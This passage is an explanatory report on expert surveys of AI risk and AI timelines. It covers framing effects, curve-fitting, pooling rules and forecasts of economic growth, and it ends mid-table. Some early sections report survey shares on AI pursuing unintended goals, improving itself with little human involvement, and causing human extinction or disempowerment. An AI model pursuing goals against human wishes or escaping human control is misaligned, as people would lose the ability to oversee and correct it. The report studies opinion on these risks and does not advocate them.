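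The experts also estimated how likely each risk they knew well was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the averages fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% for the concentration of power.

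These percentages look far more alarming than ESPAI's, given that they cover only five years. This is mainly because the threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial damage, or civilisation-scale harm to democracy or privacy would each count. An expert could give 20% while thinking only of an expensive cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

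Adding the 24 probabilities together would also be wrong, as would concluding that some catastrophe is nearly certain. One event could belong to several categories, as when criminals use a dangerous capability to carry out a cyberattack, and the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The surveys set different tasks, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. But in each survey, respondents chose harm people do with AI more often than the answer closest to losing control of AI.

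| Survey | What respondents did | Most common answer | Answer closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Rated their concern about each scenario over 30 years | Easier spread of false information: 83% substantially or extremely concerned | Powerful AI with badly set goals: 46% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Chose three of 24 risks | Weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8% | Dangerous capabilities: 21.6% |
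| Karanam | Described their main worry in their own words | Malicious use: 10.6% | Alignment and control: 4.0% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Named the biggest risk of the next ten years | Misuse by people: 37.9% | AI pursuing unintended goals: 20.4% |

Dangerous capabilities do not match the last column exactly, because Saeri and colleagues included harm that people cause by using them as well as harm from AI acting against human wishes.

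It can be true both that few researchers name existential risk as their top worry and that the median researcher gives human extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance. A researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of eventually ending human control and is almost certain to fill the internet with convincing fakes. Asked for their main worry, this person may well say misinformation, because it is already happening and they feel sure about it. They might also give a 20% chance of $100 billion in damage by 2030 and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

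ESPAI provides some evidence that this is how people answer, because it asked the same population both kinds of question. In December 2024, about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. When they rated particular scenarios, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

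About a quarter of ESPAI respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 25% or more. A risk that high would frighten most people, yet at most 8.4% of the researchers in Karanam's survey named anything similar as their greatest worry. Part of the gap could arise because the two teams recruited different people. Some respondents may also give a number for extinction when a survey requires one but rarely think about the subject otherwise. If so, the exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that few researchers dismiss the risk.

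Another concern is that AI could take over AI research, with each system helping to build a better one. In 2023, the median ESPAI respondent gave about an even chance that an argument that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years was broadly correct. By October 2026, 26.2% of Cybernews poll respondents thought that AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. In the same poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all.

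Researchers at the leading companies seem to take this possibility more seriously than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 prominent researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those in academia were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Because the interviews were about this subject, they cannot show how often researchers would raise it unprompted. The difference between companies and universities is more informative, although with 25 people it is only a first indication. It also matters for interpreting ESPAI, which probably has too few researchers from the leading companies.

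### How fast AI should develop

ESPAI respondents split almost evenly on the right pace of AI development. When asked in December 2024 which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% chose a slower pace, and 29% chose the current pace. The share choosing a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9% since the previous round.

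Researchers who worry about extinction do not all want slower development. If 51% gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10% and only 34% preferred slower development, then at least one respondent in six saw a substantial risk but did not prefer to slow down. The true share could be much larger. These respondents might believe that AI's benefits, in medicine for example, justify the risk, or that a slower pace would not make AI safer.

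Respondents to the October 2026 Cybernews poll favoured caution more clearly. Asked about the most advanced systems, 39.2% wanted development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Support for a slowdown or a halt therefore came to 55%, compared with 34% in ESPAI. Researchers may have become more cautious in the 22 months between the surveys, during which AI advanced a great deal. But the Cybernews sample was small, its question covered only the most advanced systems, and "slower" means something different when the current pace is faster.

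The results differ when the question doesn't refer to the current pace. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Opposing the fastest possible development is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown, since someone who is content with the current pace could also oppose it. Politicians could therefore cite figures from these three surveys either for or against a slowdown.

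Researchers agree much more about safety research. In December 2024, 72% of ESPAI respondents wanted society to give it more or much more priority. More safety research appeals to people on both sides of the argument about speed because it could make fast development less dangerous and help show whether slowing down is necessary. It is also easy for researchers to support, because the question does not require them to say what should receive less money or which kinds of safety work are worth funding.

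Respondents to the AAAI survey showed a similar preference for caution without calling for a stop. In that survey, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Among those who answered its questions about ethics and safety, 75% counted misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges, which fits the high level of concern in ESPAI. And 55.63% thought that people working on immediate harms and those working on long-term dangers should coordinate better.

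The experts in the Delphi study also largely agreed about who should act, even though they had chosen very different top concerns. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they gave the highest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable and gave them much less responsibility. Some of this agreement may come from the process, since participants saw one another's ratings between rounds. It is still useful to governments, because a rule about developers' duties can address several risks at once, before experts agree on which is the worst.

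## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

In every ESPAI round, respondents have put full automation of labour (FAOL) at least half a century later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two definitions describe almost the same event. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one question or the other, so the two groups should hold much the same views, and the gap must come from the questions. When the way a question is asked changes the answers, survey researchers call it a *framing effect*.

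### Every task and every occupation

HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The FAOL question first defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, then defines FAOL as arriving "when all occupations are fully automatable". Both questions give the same instructions about human advantages and adoption.

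An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, makes incisions, closes wounds and decides what to do when something goes wrong. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do each of these and also the task of combining them. So once HLMI exists, FAOL should exist too. FAOL could even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI, but in the forecasts it is lower.

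| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL divided by wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap measured in years is smallest in the latest round, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. The gap has grown in every round relative to the wait for HLMI. The FAOL date is also less stable. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. The averaged FAOL curve rises very slowly (Adamczewski puts its 80% point in 2843), so a small change in the answers can shift the 50% date by decades.

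The gap is just as clear in the raw answers, before curve-fitting. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and of FAOL within 70 years. Among those who gave probabilities instead of years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Respondents may not see the definitions as equivalent. "Every task" may bring to mind the separate, well-specified problems on which researchers test AI systems, while "surgeon" brings to mind a whole person at work. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, quotes a similar suggestion from an earlier version of the ESPAI report. After trying the questions on test respondents, the ESPAI team thought people might include physical work when they imagine automating an occupation but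 not when they imagine automating a task.

The same passage suggests that some respondents read FAOL as requiring adoption, despite the instruction. This mistake would be easy to make, and it would lead to later forecasts, because a machine could be able to do a surgeon's job long before the last surgeon retires.

The questions asked before FAOL may also affect the answers. Respondents first estimate when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate its date too. They therefore reach the FAOL question with a hard case in mind, and FAOL cannot come before that occupation is automatable. HLMI respondents get no such prompt, even though their milestone also depends on the hardest task. If this is the main cause of the gap between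 the two forecasts, the FAOL answers may be better considered and the headline HLMI date may be too early. But the example can also mislead, for instance if a respondent thinks of a priest and forgets that the definition excludes advantages of simply being human.

Finally, only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap by itself. To lower the chance of automation within 20 years from 30% to 2%, disruption would have to prevent it in 14 out of 15 cases where it would otherwise have happened, which would be an extremely pessimistic forecast.

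The survey assigned the questions to respondents at random, so the gap between the forecasts comes from the questions themselves. It appeared in four rounds, which rules out chance. The data don't show which difference between the questions causes it, because the definition, the instruction about disruption and the preceding questions all change together. AI Impacts could separate these effects by, for example, giving some respondents the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) without the list of occupations.

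It is also unclear which date is closer to what respondents believe. Extrapolating from the pace of progress in respondents' own areas gives 19 years, which is much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for FAOL and so weakly supports the earlier date. Adamczewski avoids choosing between them by merging the answers to the two questions into one estimate.

### Naming a year or a probability

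The format of the answer affects the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. In the fixed-years framing, they give probabilities for set periods. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers in both framings. If they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, they would also answer "20 years" when asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance.

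Suppose a researcher thinks that high-level machine intelligence is "twenty years away or so, but possibly a lot more". Asked how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, this researcher might say 5, 20 and 50. Asked instead for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, the same researcher might say 10%, 30% and 50%, because they may hesitate to give even odds to something so dramatic within 20 years. The same vague belief then gives two quite different forecasts, with a 50% chance reached after 20 years in the first and 40 years in the second.

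| | Forecast from the answers in years | Forecast from the answers in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | about 23% | 10% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | about 77% | 50% |

The researcher is invented, but the answers are the 2023 medians for the two groups of respondents. In the table, the 50% date is 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. The official figures, which average everyone's fitted curves, also differ by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues report 17 years for respondents who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The fixed-years framing also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

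The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones. Adamczewski shows it for the job of retail salesperson. Of the respondents who named years, about 85% expected machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do this job by 2043. Of those who gave a probability for 2043, only about half put it at 50% or higher.

It is uncertain why people give later dates when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. When judging the probability of something that has never happened, they may start from a low number and not move far enough up. Or, when naming a year, they may start from the present and not move far enough into the future. Either habit would produce the pattern, and the ESPAI data are not enough to distinguish between them.

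Some evidence favours asking for values at fixed probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 people recruited online forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. They answered some questions by giving values for fixed probabilities and others by spreading probabilities over fixed ranges of values. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 when the probabilities were fixed and 0.26 when the values were fixed, so fixed probabilities made it easier to tell consistently good forecasters from lucky ones.

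This modestly favours the ESPAI format that gives earlier dates. However, a format can be good at ranking forecasters without making their average answer more accurate. Zhu and colleagues also used different scoring rules for the two formats, which may account for some of the difference. Fixed probabilities confused some participants, who gave values that fell where they should have risen. Forecasting next month's exchange rate is also very different from forecasting HLMI.

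### Odds and percentages

The largest framing effect in this field comes from a survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. One group of respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. Another group answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

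The second group also saw examples of unlikely events, including being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the odds format. The median answer of 1 in 15 million was just below the odds in the presidential example, which suggests that respondents used the examples as a scale and placed extinction at its far end.

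Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* debated why the wording changed the forecasts. One expected the examples to matter most. Another thought the format alone would change the answers, because people usually hear odds for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections. They discussed a test that would show one group the same rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of a die landing on five.

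Neither group consisted of AI researchers, so the experiment does not show that ESPAI's figures for extinction or disempowerment are inflated. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts there already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the conclusion. A factor of 750, for example, would turn 5% into 1 in 15,000.

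In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI respondents say 5% when they mean something minuscule. Someone whose true estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had all meant tiny numbers. Finally, researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines give figures similar to those of other respondents, or somewhat higher.

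These are good arguments against a rounding error, but they are less convincing if respondents have no true estimate to round and instead pick a number that seems reasonable on the scale in front of them. The third argument is the strongest against that possibility, because people who have thought about the subject should depend less on the scale, though they may have chosen to think about it because they were already worried.

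Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thought the tournament's extinction estimates could be too high or too low. The same caution applies to ESPAI's estimates until someone repeats the odds experiment with AI researchers.

### A share of votes and a probability

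The wording of a question also led to the mistaken 23% chance of rapid progress in the first version of LEAP's report. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress.

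Bouchard criticised the question on 14 November 2025 and added six days later that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. By 2 December the institute had corrected its report.

An expert who predicts that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could hold any of several views about AI, depending on how the expert expects the panel to vote. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress is either rapid or not. The expected share is then the probability of rapid progress times the share who would choose "rapid" in that case, plus the probability that progress is not rapid times the share who would choose "rapid" anyway. Three experts with very different views of AI can therefore all correctly answer 23%.

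| Expert | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Expert's own chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 19% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 33% |

For expert A, the sum is 0.043 × 90% + 0.957 × 20%, or about 23%. Most of the predicted votes come from panellists who would mistakenly choose "rapid". If A thought rapid progress had a 23% chance, the right answer would be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

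Even that depends on the scoring rule, as titotal, a forum writer, points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards predicting the average share. If it used absolute error, an expert with the same beliefs should predict the more likely result, 20%. Few people are likely to work this out halfway through a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the corrected wording may misstate what those respondents meant, even though it matches the question the institute asked.

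The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, whereas it can count the panel's votes and score every forecast. Karger also argued that a stubborn panellist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can still give useful information about everyone else. But titotal replied that a single number cannot separate what someone thinks about AI from what they think about the panel. titotal proposed asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding questions about the votes so that the institute has something to score. That seems right, although it makes the survey longer. The problem affects one of 18 questions, and titotal agreed that it does not undermine the report as a whole.

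Bouchard originally argued that describing the slowest of the three scenarios as "slow" could push respondents towards expecting faster progress. That scenario includes AI that can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's writers, replied that anyone expecting less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Without a second version of the question to compare, nobody can tell whether the descriptions affected the answers.

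### Do experts have a settled forecast?

No ESPAI respondent answers both the HLMI and the FAOL question, so the survey can't directly show how the wording changes an individual's answer. But the group results put a lower limit on how many respondents would change their answers. In 2023, 85% of the respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI said 50 years or less, and half of those who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL said 70 years or more. Because the questions were assigned at random, each group shows roughly how the other would have answered. At least 35% of respondents (85% + 50% − 100%) would therefore have given 50 years or less for HLMI and 70 or more for FAOL.

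The 50% date doubles between naming years and giving probabilities, even though the event is identical. Respondents could explain other differences by saying that they took the questions to be about different events, but not this one. Many probably had no date in mind and worked one out when AI Impacts asked, since few of them had thought extensively about the timing. Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions across framings as one of the survey's most serious limitations.

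Published expert forecasts differ partly because the questions differ. If one respondent gives full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance within 50 years and another gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 20, they may not disagree about AI. Surveys with different wording are even harder to compare, and a gap of ten or twenty years between their headline dates could easily come from the questions alone.

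Wording does not explain all of the disagreement, because people who answered the same HLMI question in the same format still disagreed by decades. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Those experts all answered the same questions, although the scenario question shows that they may have read them differently.

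If the wording stays the same, changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. In 2023, the question format that produced later dates for HLMI gave a wait of 34 years, which was still shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Researchers therefore expected HLMI sooner than they had in 2022, whichever way AI Impacts asked, although the survey could not narrow the date to within a decade or two.

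## How many forecasts are combined into one

ESPAI's 2023 headline date for HLMI, 2047, is the year when the average of the respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%. Another analyst could fit the curves differently or combine them by another rule. They could also include the FAOL answers, which moves the date by decades.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Some respondents named years and others gave probabilities, so analysts can't average the raw answers directly. Curves solve this because analysts can read a probability for any year from each one. They also make survey rounds comparable, since "20 years from now" means a different calendar year in each round.

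ESPAI uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% in the present, rise and level off towards 100%. One number sets the shape of the curve and another stretches it along the time axis. If a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, a gamma curve that passes through the 20-year answer can give about 10% at 5 years and 88% at 50.

Other answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can usually match only two of the three points. Adamczewski shows that the ESPAI method sometimes matches two points and misses the third badly. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gives 99.98%.

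This happens because the method minimises the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)². By that measure, changing someone's 90% to 99.98% is about as bad as changing 50% to 60%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, −Σ[pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)], which penalises the first error about 26 times as heavily as the second.

Adamczewski informally estimates that the squared-error method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly, which can badly distort individual forecasts. Yet the pooled curve, and therefore the headline date, hardly changes when the fitting uses log loss, other standard families of curves, or a flexible curve that passes through all three points. This may be because most of the gamma fits are acceptable.

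A gamma curve also cannot represent the belief that HLMI may never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. It can only approximate that belief with a very long tail.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

If three experts give a milestone a 70%, 25% and 5% chance of arriving by 2035, the mean is 33% and the median is 25%. Another option is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability p is converted into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 2.33, 0.33 and 0.053. The product of the three is 0.041, and its cube root is 0.345. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.345/1.345, or about 26%.

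The rules react very differently when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| The three experts' probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 33% | 25% | 26% |
| 70%, 25%, 0.1% | 32% | 25% | 8% |
| 70%, 25%, 0% | 32% | 25% | 0% |
| 99%, 25%, 5% | 43% | 25% | 55% |

The mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the milestone is a third of 70% plus a third of 25% plus a third of 5%, or 33%. But if the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would only fall to about 32%, even though that expert would consider the event fifty times less likely.

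The median is a good choice when some respondents may have misread the question or answered carelessly, because a wild answer counts no more than a mildly high or low one. But this is also true of extreme answers that have good reasons behind them. If the most optimistic expert learned of a breakthrough and raised their forecast from 70% to 99%, a median of 25% would not change.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who mean their extreme numbers literally. It also treats shared news consistently. If a new result doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the mean in this example would rise by only 57%. Its weakness is that a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, or undefined if another expert answers 100%.

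That weakness rules out the geometric mean of odds for ESPAI, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. When Adamczewski raised every value below 10% to 10% and lowered every value above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched ESPAI's ordinary mean. So the ordinary mean treats a one-in-a-thousand forecast much like a one-in-ten forecast. This is odd in a survey that asks half of its respondents for the years at which they would give probabilities of 10% and 90%.

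None of these rules can give a result outside the range of the individual forecasts, although the right answer sometimes lies outside it. Suppose an event starts with an even chance, and two experts with separate evidence each conclude that the chance is 80%. Each expert's evidence favours the event by 4 to 1, so the combined evidence favours it by 16 to 1, which is a chance of 94%. All three rules would still give 80%. ESPAI respondents read many of the same papers and so share much of their evidence. Their combined forecast would therefore need a smaller correction, but nobody knows how much smaller.

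An analyst could also average the years in which the experts' curves reach each probability, instead of the probabilities they give for each year. A few respondents give enormous numbers, which makes the mean useless for this. In 2023, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. The median gives the same curve whether it is taken over years or probabilities. For example, if half of the experts' curves have reached 50% by 2045, the median probability for 2045 is 50%.

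### What the rules do to a whole curve

The choice of rule often changes the early and late parts of the pooled curve more than it changes the headline date. The table below extends the three-expert example to other years.

| Chance of the milestone by | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 10% | 1% | 17% | 10% | 8% |
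| 2035 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 33% | 25% | 26% |
| 2045 | 90% | 50% | 15% | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| 2060 | 97% | 75% | 35% | 69% | 75% | 79% |
| 2080 | 99% | 90% | 60% | 83% | 90% | 92% |

All three rules put the 50% date in 2044 or 2045. But the mean gives a 17% chance of the milestone by 2030, about twice the chance given by the geometric mean of odds. It also gives a 17% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by 2080, compared with 10% for the median. The first difference would matter to a government preparing for early arrival, but it can't be seen from the 50% date alone.

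Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers about HLMI, FAOL and four specific occupations. A few optimists raise the mean above the median in the early years, and a few sceptics hold it below the median later.

The effect on the headline date was also modest in the real data. Among respondents who named years for HLMI in 2023, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while Grace and colleagues report 17 years from the same group's averaged curves.

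Some surveys don't fit curves. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* takes the median of the forecasters' individual medians. For participants in its previous survey, this gave 2030 for HLMI, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The rule is simple and robust, but it discards the uncertainty each forecaster reported. The rule probably explains little of the gap between 2030 and ESPAI's dates in the 2040s, since a similar change moves ESPAI's figure by only a few years. More likely explanations are the difference in who was surveyed and AI Futures Project's easier milestone.

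### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski recommended four changes to the way AI Impacts analyses and presents its results, with very different levels of confidence in them.

| Change | Effect | Adamczewski's confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Use flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal effect on the pooled curve | High |
| Pool with the median instead of the mean | Large effect on the pooled curve | Very low |
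| Merge the HLMI and FAOL answers | Large effect on the headline | Moderate |
| Show the range of the middle half of respondents | Large effect on what readers understand | Very high |

The first three changes together produce a very different forecast from the published ones.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
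| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, with medians and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's recalculation puts FAOL in 2110, six years earlier than the official figure of 2116.)

The merged 50% date is 26 years later than the headline HLMI date. Nearly all of this gap comes from including the FAOL answers, because Adamczewski's other changes barely move the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL.

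The median has a stronger effect on the later dates. The merged forecast takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. Surprisingly, combining two groups with such different answers makes the forecast look more certain than either group's. With the original method, the HLMI curve is at 80% in 2110 and the FAOL curve is at 50%, so their mean is only 65%. The median passes 80% seven years earlier because it doesn't depend on how far away the most sceptical respondents think automation is.

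Adamczewski argues for merging partly because of how people use the survey. Of 20 academic works that cite the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only HLMI and one gave both, so publishing both dates did little to make readers aware of the later one, FAOL. Grace and colleagues already merge answers given in years with answers given as probabilities, even though the two formats give dates that differ by a factor of two.

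However, those two formats ask about the same event, whereas some respondents may think of HLMI and FAOL as different events. If so, the merged date is not a forecast of either one. The merged date also depends on how much weight each question gets. Adamczewski gave them equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. Counting each person equally would have given HLMI 69% of the weight and produced an earlier date.

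Showing the range of answers is easier to defend because no one has to decide which pooling rule or question is best. Adamczewski also recommends giving two dates instead of one, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This makes the uncertainty harder to overlook, but readers still cannot tell how much of it comes from disagreement.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A pooled forecast can be wide because every expert is unsure or because confident experts disagree. The law of total variance separates the two:

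Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | expert)] + Var(E[Y | expert])

Here Y is the quantity the experts are forecasting, such as the number of years until a milestone. The first term is the average variance of the experts' individual forecast distributions, or within-expert uncertainty. The second is the variance of their expected values, or between-expert disagreement. Their sum is the variance of the distribution obtained by averaging the experts' probabilities.

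Suppose three experts expect a milestone in 2, 3 and 7 years, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2 years. Their variances are 1, 1 and 4, so the within-expert part is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The mean of the expected values is 4, and the experts differ from it by −2, −1 and 3 years. The between-expert part is the average of the squared differences, (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. Disagreement between the experts makes up 4.7 of the total variance of 6.7, or 70%.

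The between-expert part also measures how much averaging reduces squared error. If three experts forecast 2, 3 and 7 years and the milestone arrives after 6, their squared errors are 16, 9 and 1, with an average of 8.7. The mean forecast of 4 years has a squared error of 4. The difference of 4.7 equals the between-expert variance, and it would be the same whatever the outcome. The mean forecast's squared error is therefore always lower than the experts' average squared error, unless all the experts agree. The best expert can still be more accurate than the mean forecast, as the one who expected 7 years is here.

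However, averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If all three experts had named dates 10 years too late, their mean would also be 10 years too late. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy forecasts can be fairly accurate, but they take the large framing effects in their survey as evidence against relying on averaging. A larger sample would not help, because the wording of a question can push most respondents in the same direction.

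The split between uncertainty and disagreement also depends on how accurately experts state their own uncertainty. If the three experts doubled their standard deviations but kept the same best guesses, the within-expert part of the variance would rise from 2 to 8, and the share due to disagreement would fall from 70% to 37%. Overconfident experts therefore make disagreement look more important than it is. Variance is also a poor measure for AI timelines, because one answer of a million years would outweigh all the others. It works better for quantities with a limited range, such as economic growth.

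### A decomposition of forecasts about AI and the economy

The 14% chance that economists gave to rapid AI progress by 2030 comes from a study that uses this kind of decomposition. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took participants eight hours on average, and about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

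Participants considered three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but businesses don't have to have adopted it yet.

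On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate scenario 47.4% and the rapid scenario 14.0%. They also forecast annual economic growth, overall and in each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for two five-year periods.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
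| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Most participants expected growth to stay close to its recent rate of about 2.4% a year. Even with rapid AI progress, no group's median forecast came near the 30% that some writers on AI and growth discuss. The reason economists gave most often was that businesses take time to adopt new technology. Karger and colleagues add that participants may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

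The study combined forecasts in two ways. For its main results, it took the median of the participants' 10th percentiles, and did the same for the 50th and 90th. The economists' combined forecast for growth in 2025–2029 then ranges from 1.0% to 4.0%. The study also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, which gives a range of 0.7% to 4.6%. The second range is wider largely because it includes disagreement between experts as well as each person's uncertainty. It may be the less accurate forecast, since Karger and colleagues cite research showing that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces a miscalibrated one, but the first method cannot show how much experts disagree.

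Karger and colleagues then divided the variance of the averaged distributions by scenario as well as by forecaster. They had percentiles only for the overall and rapid-scenario forecasts, so they treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario and inferred its distribution from the other two. They left out 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, because they could not make this inference from answers that were inconsistent or poorly described by the fitted curves.

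| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
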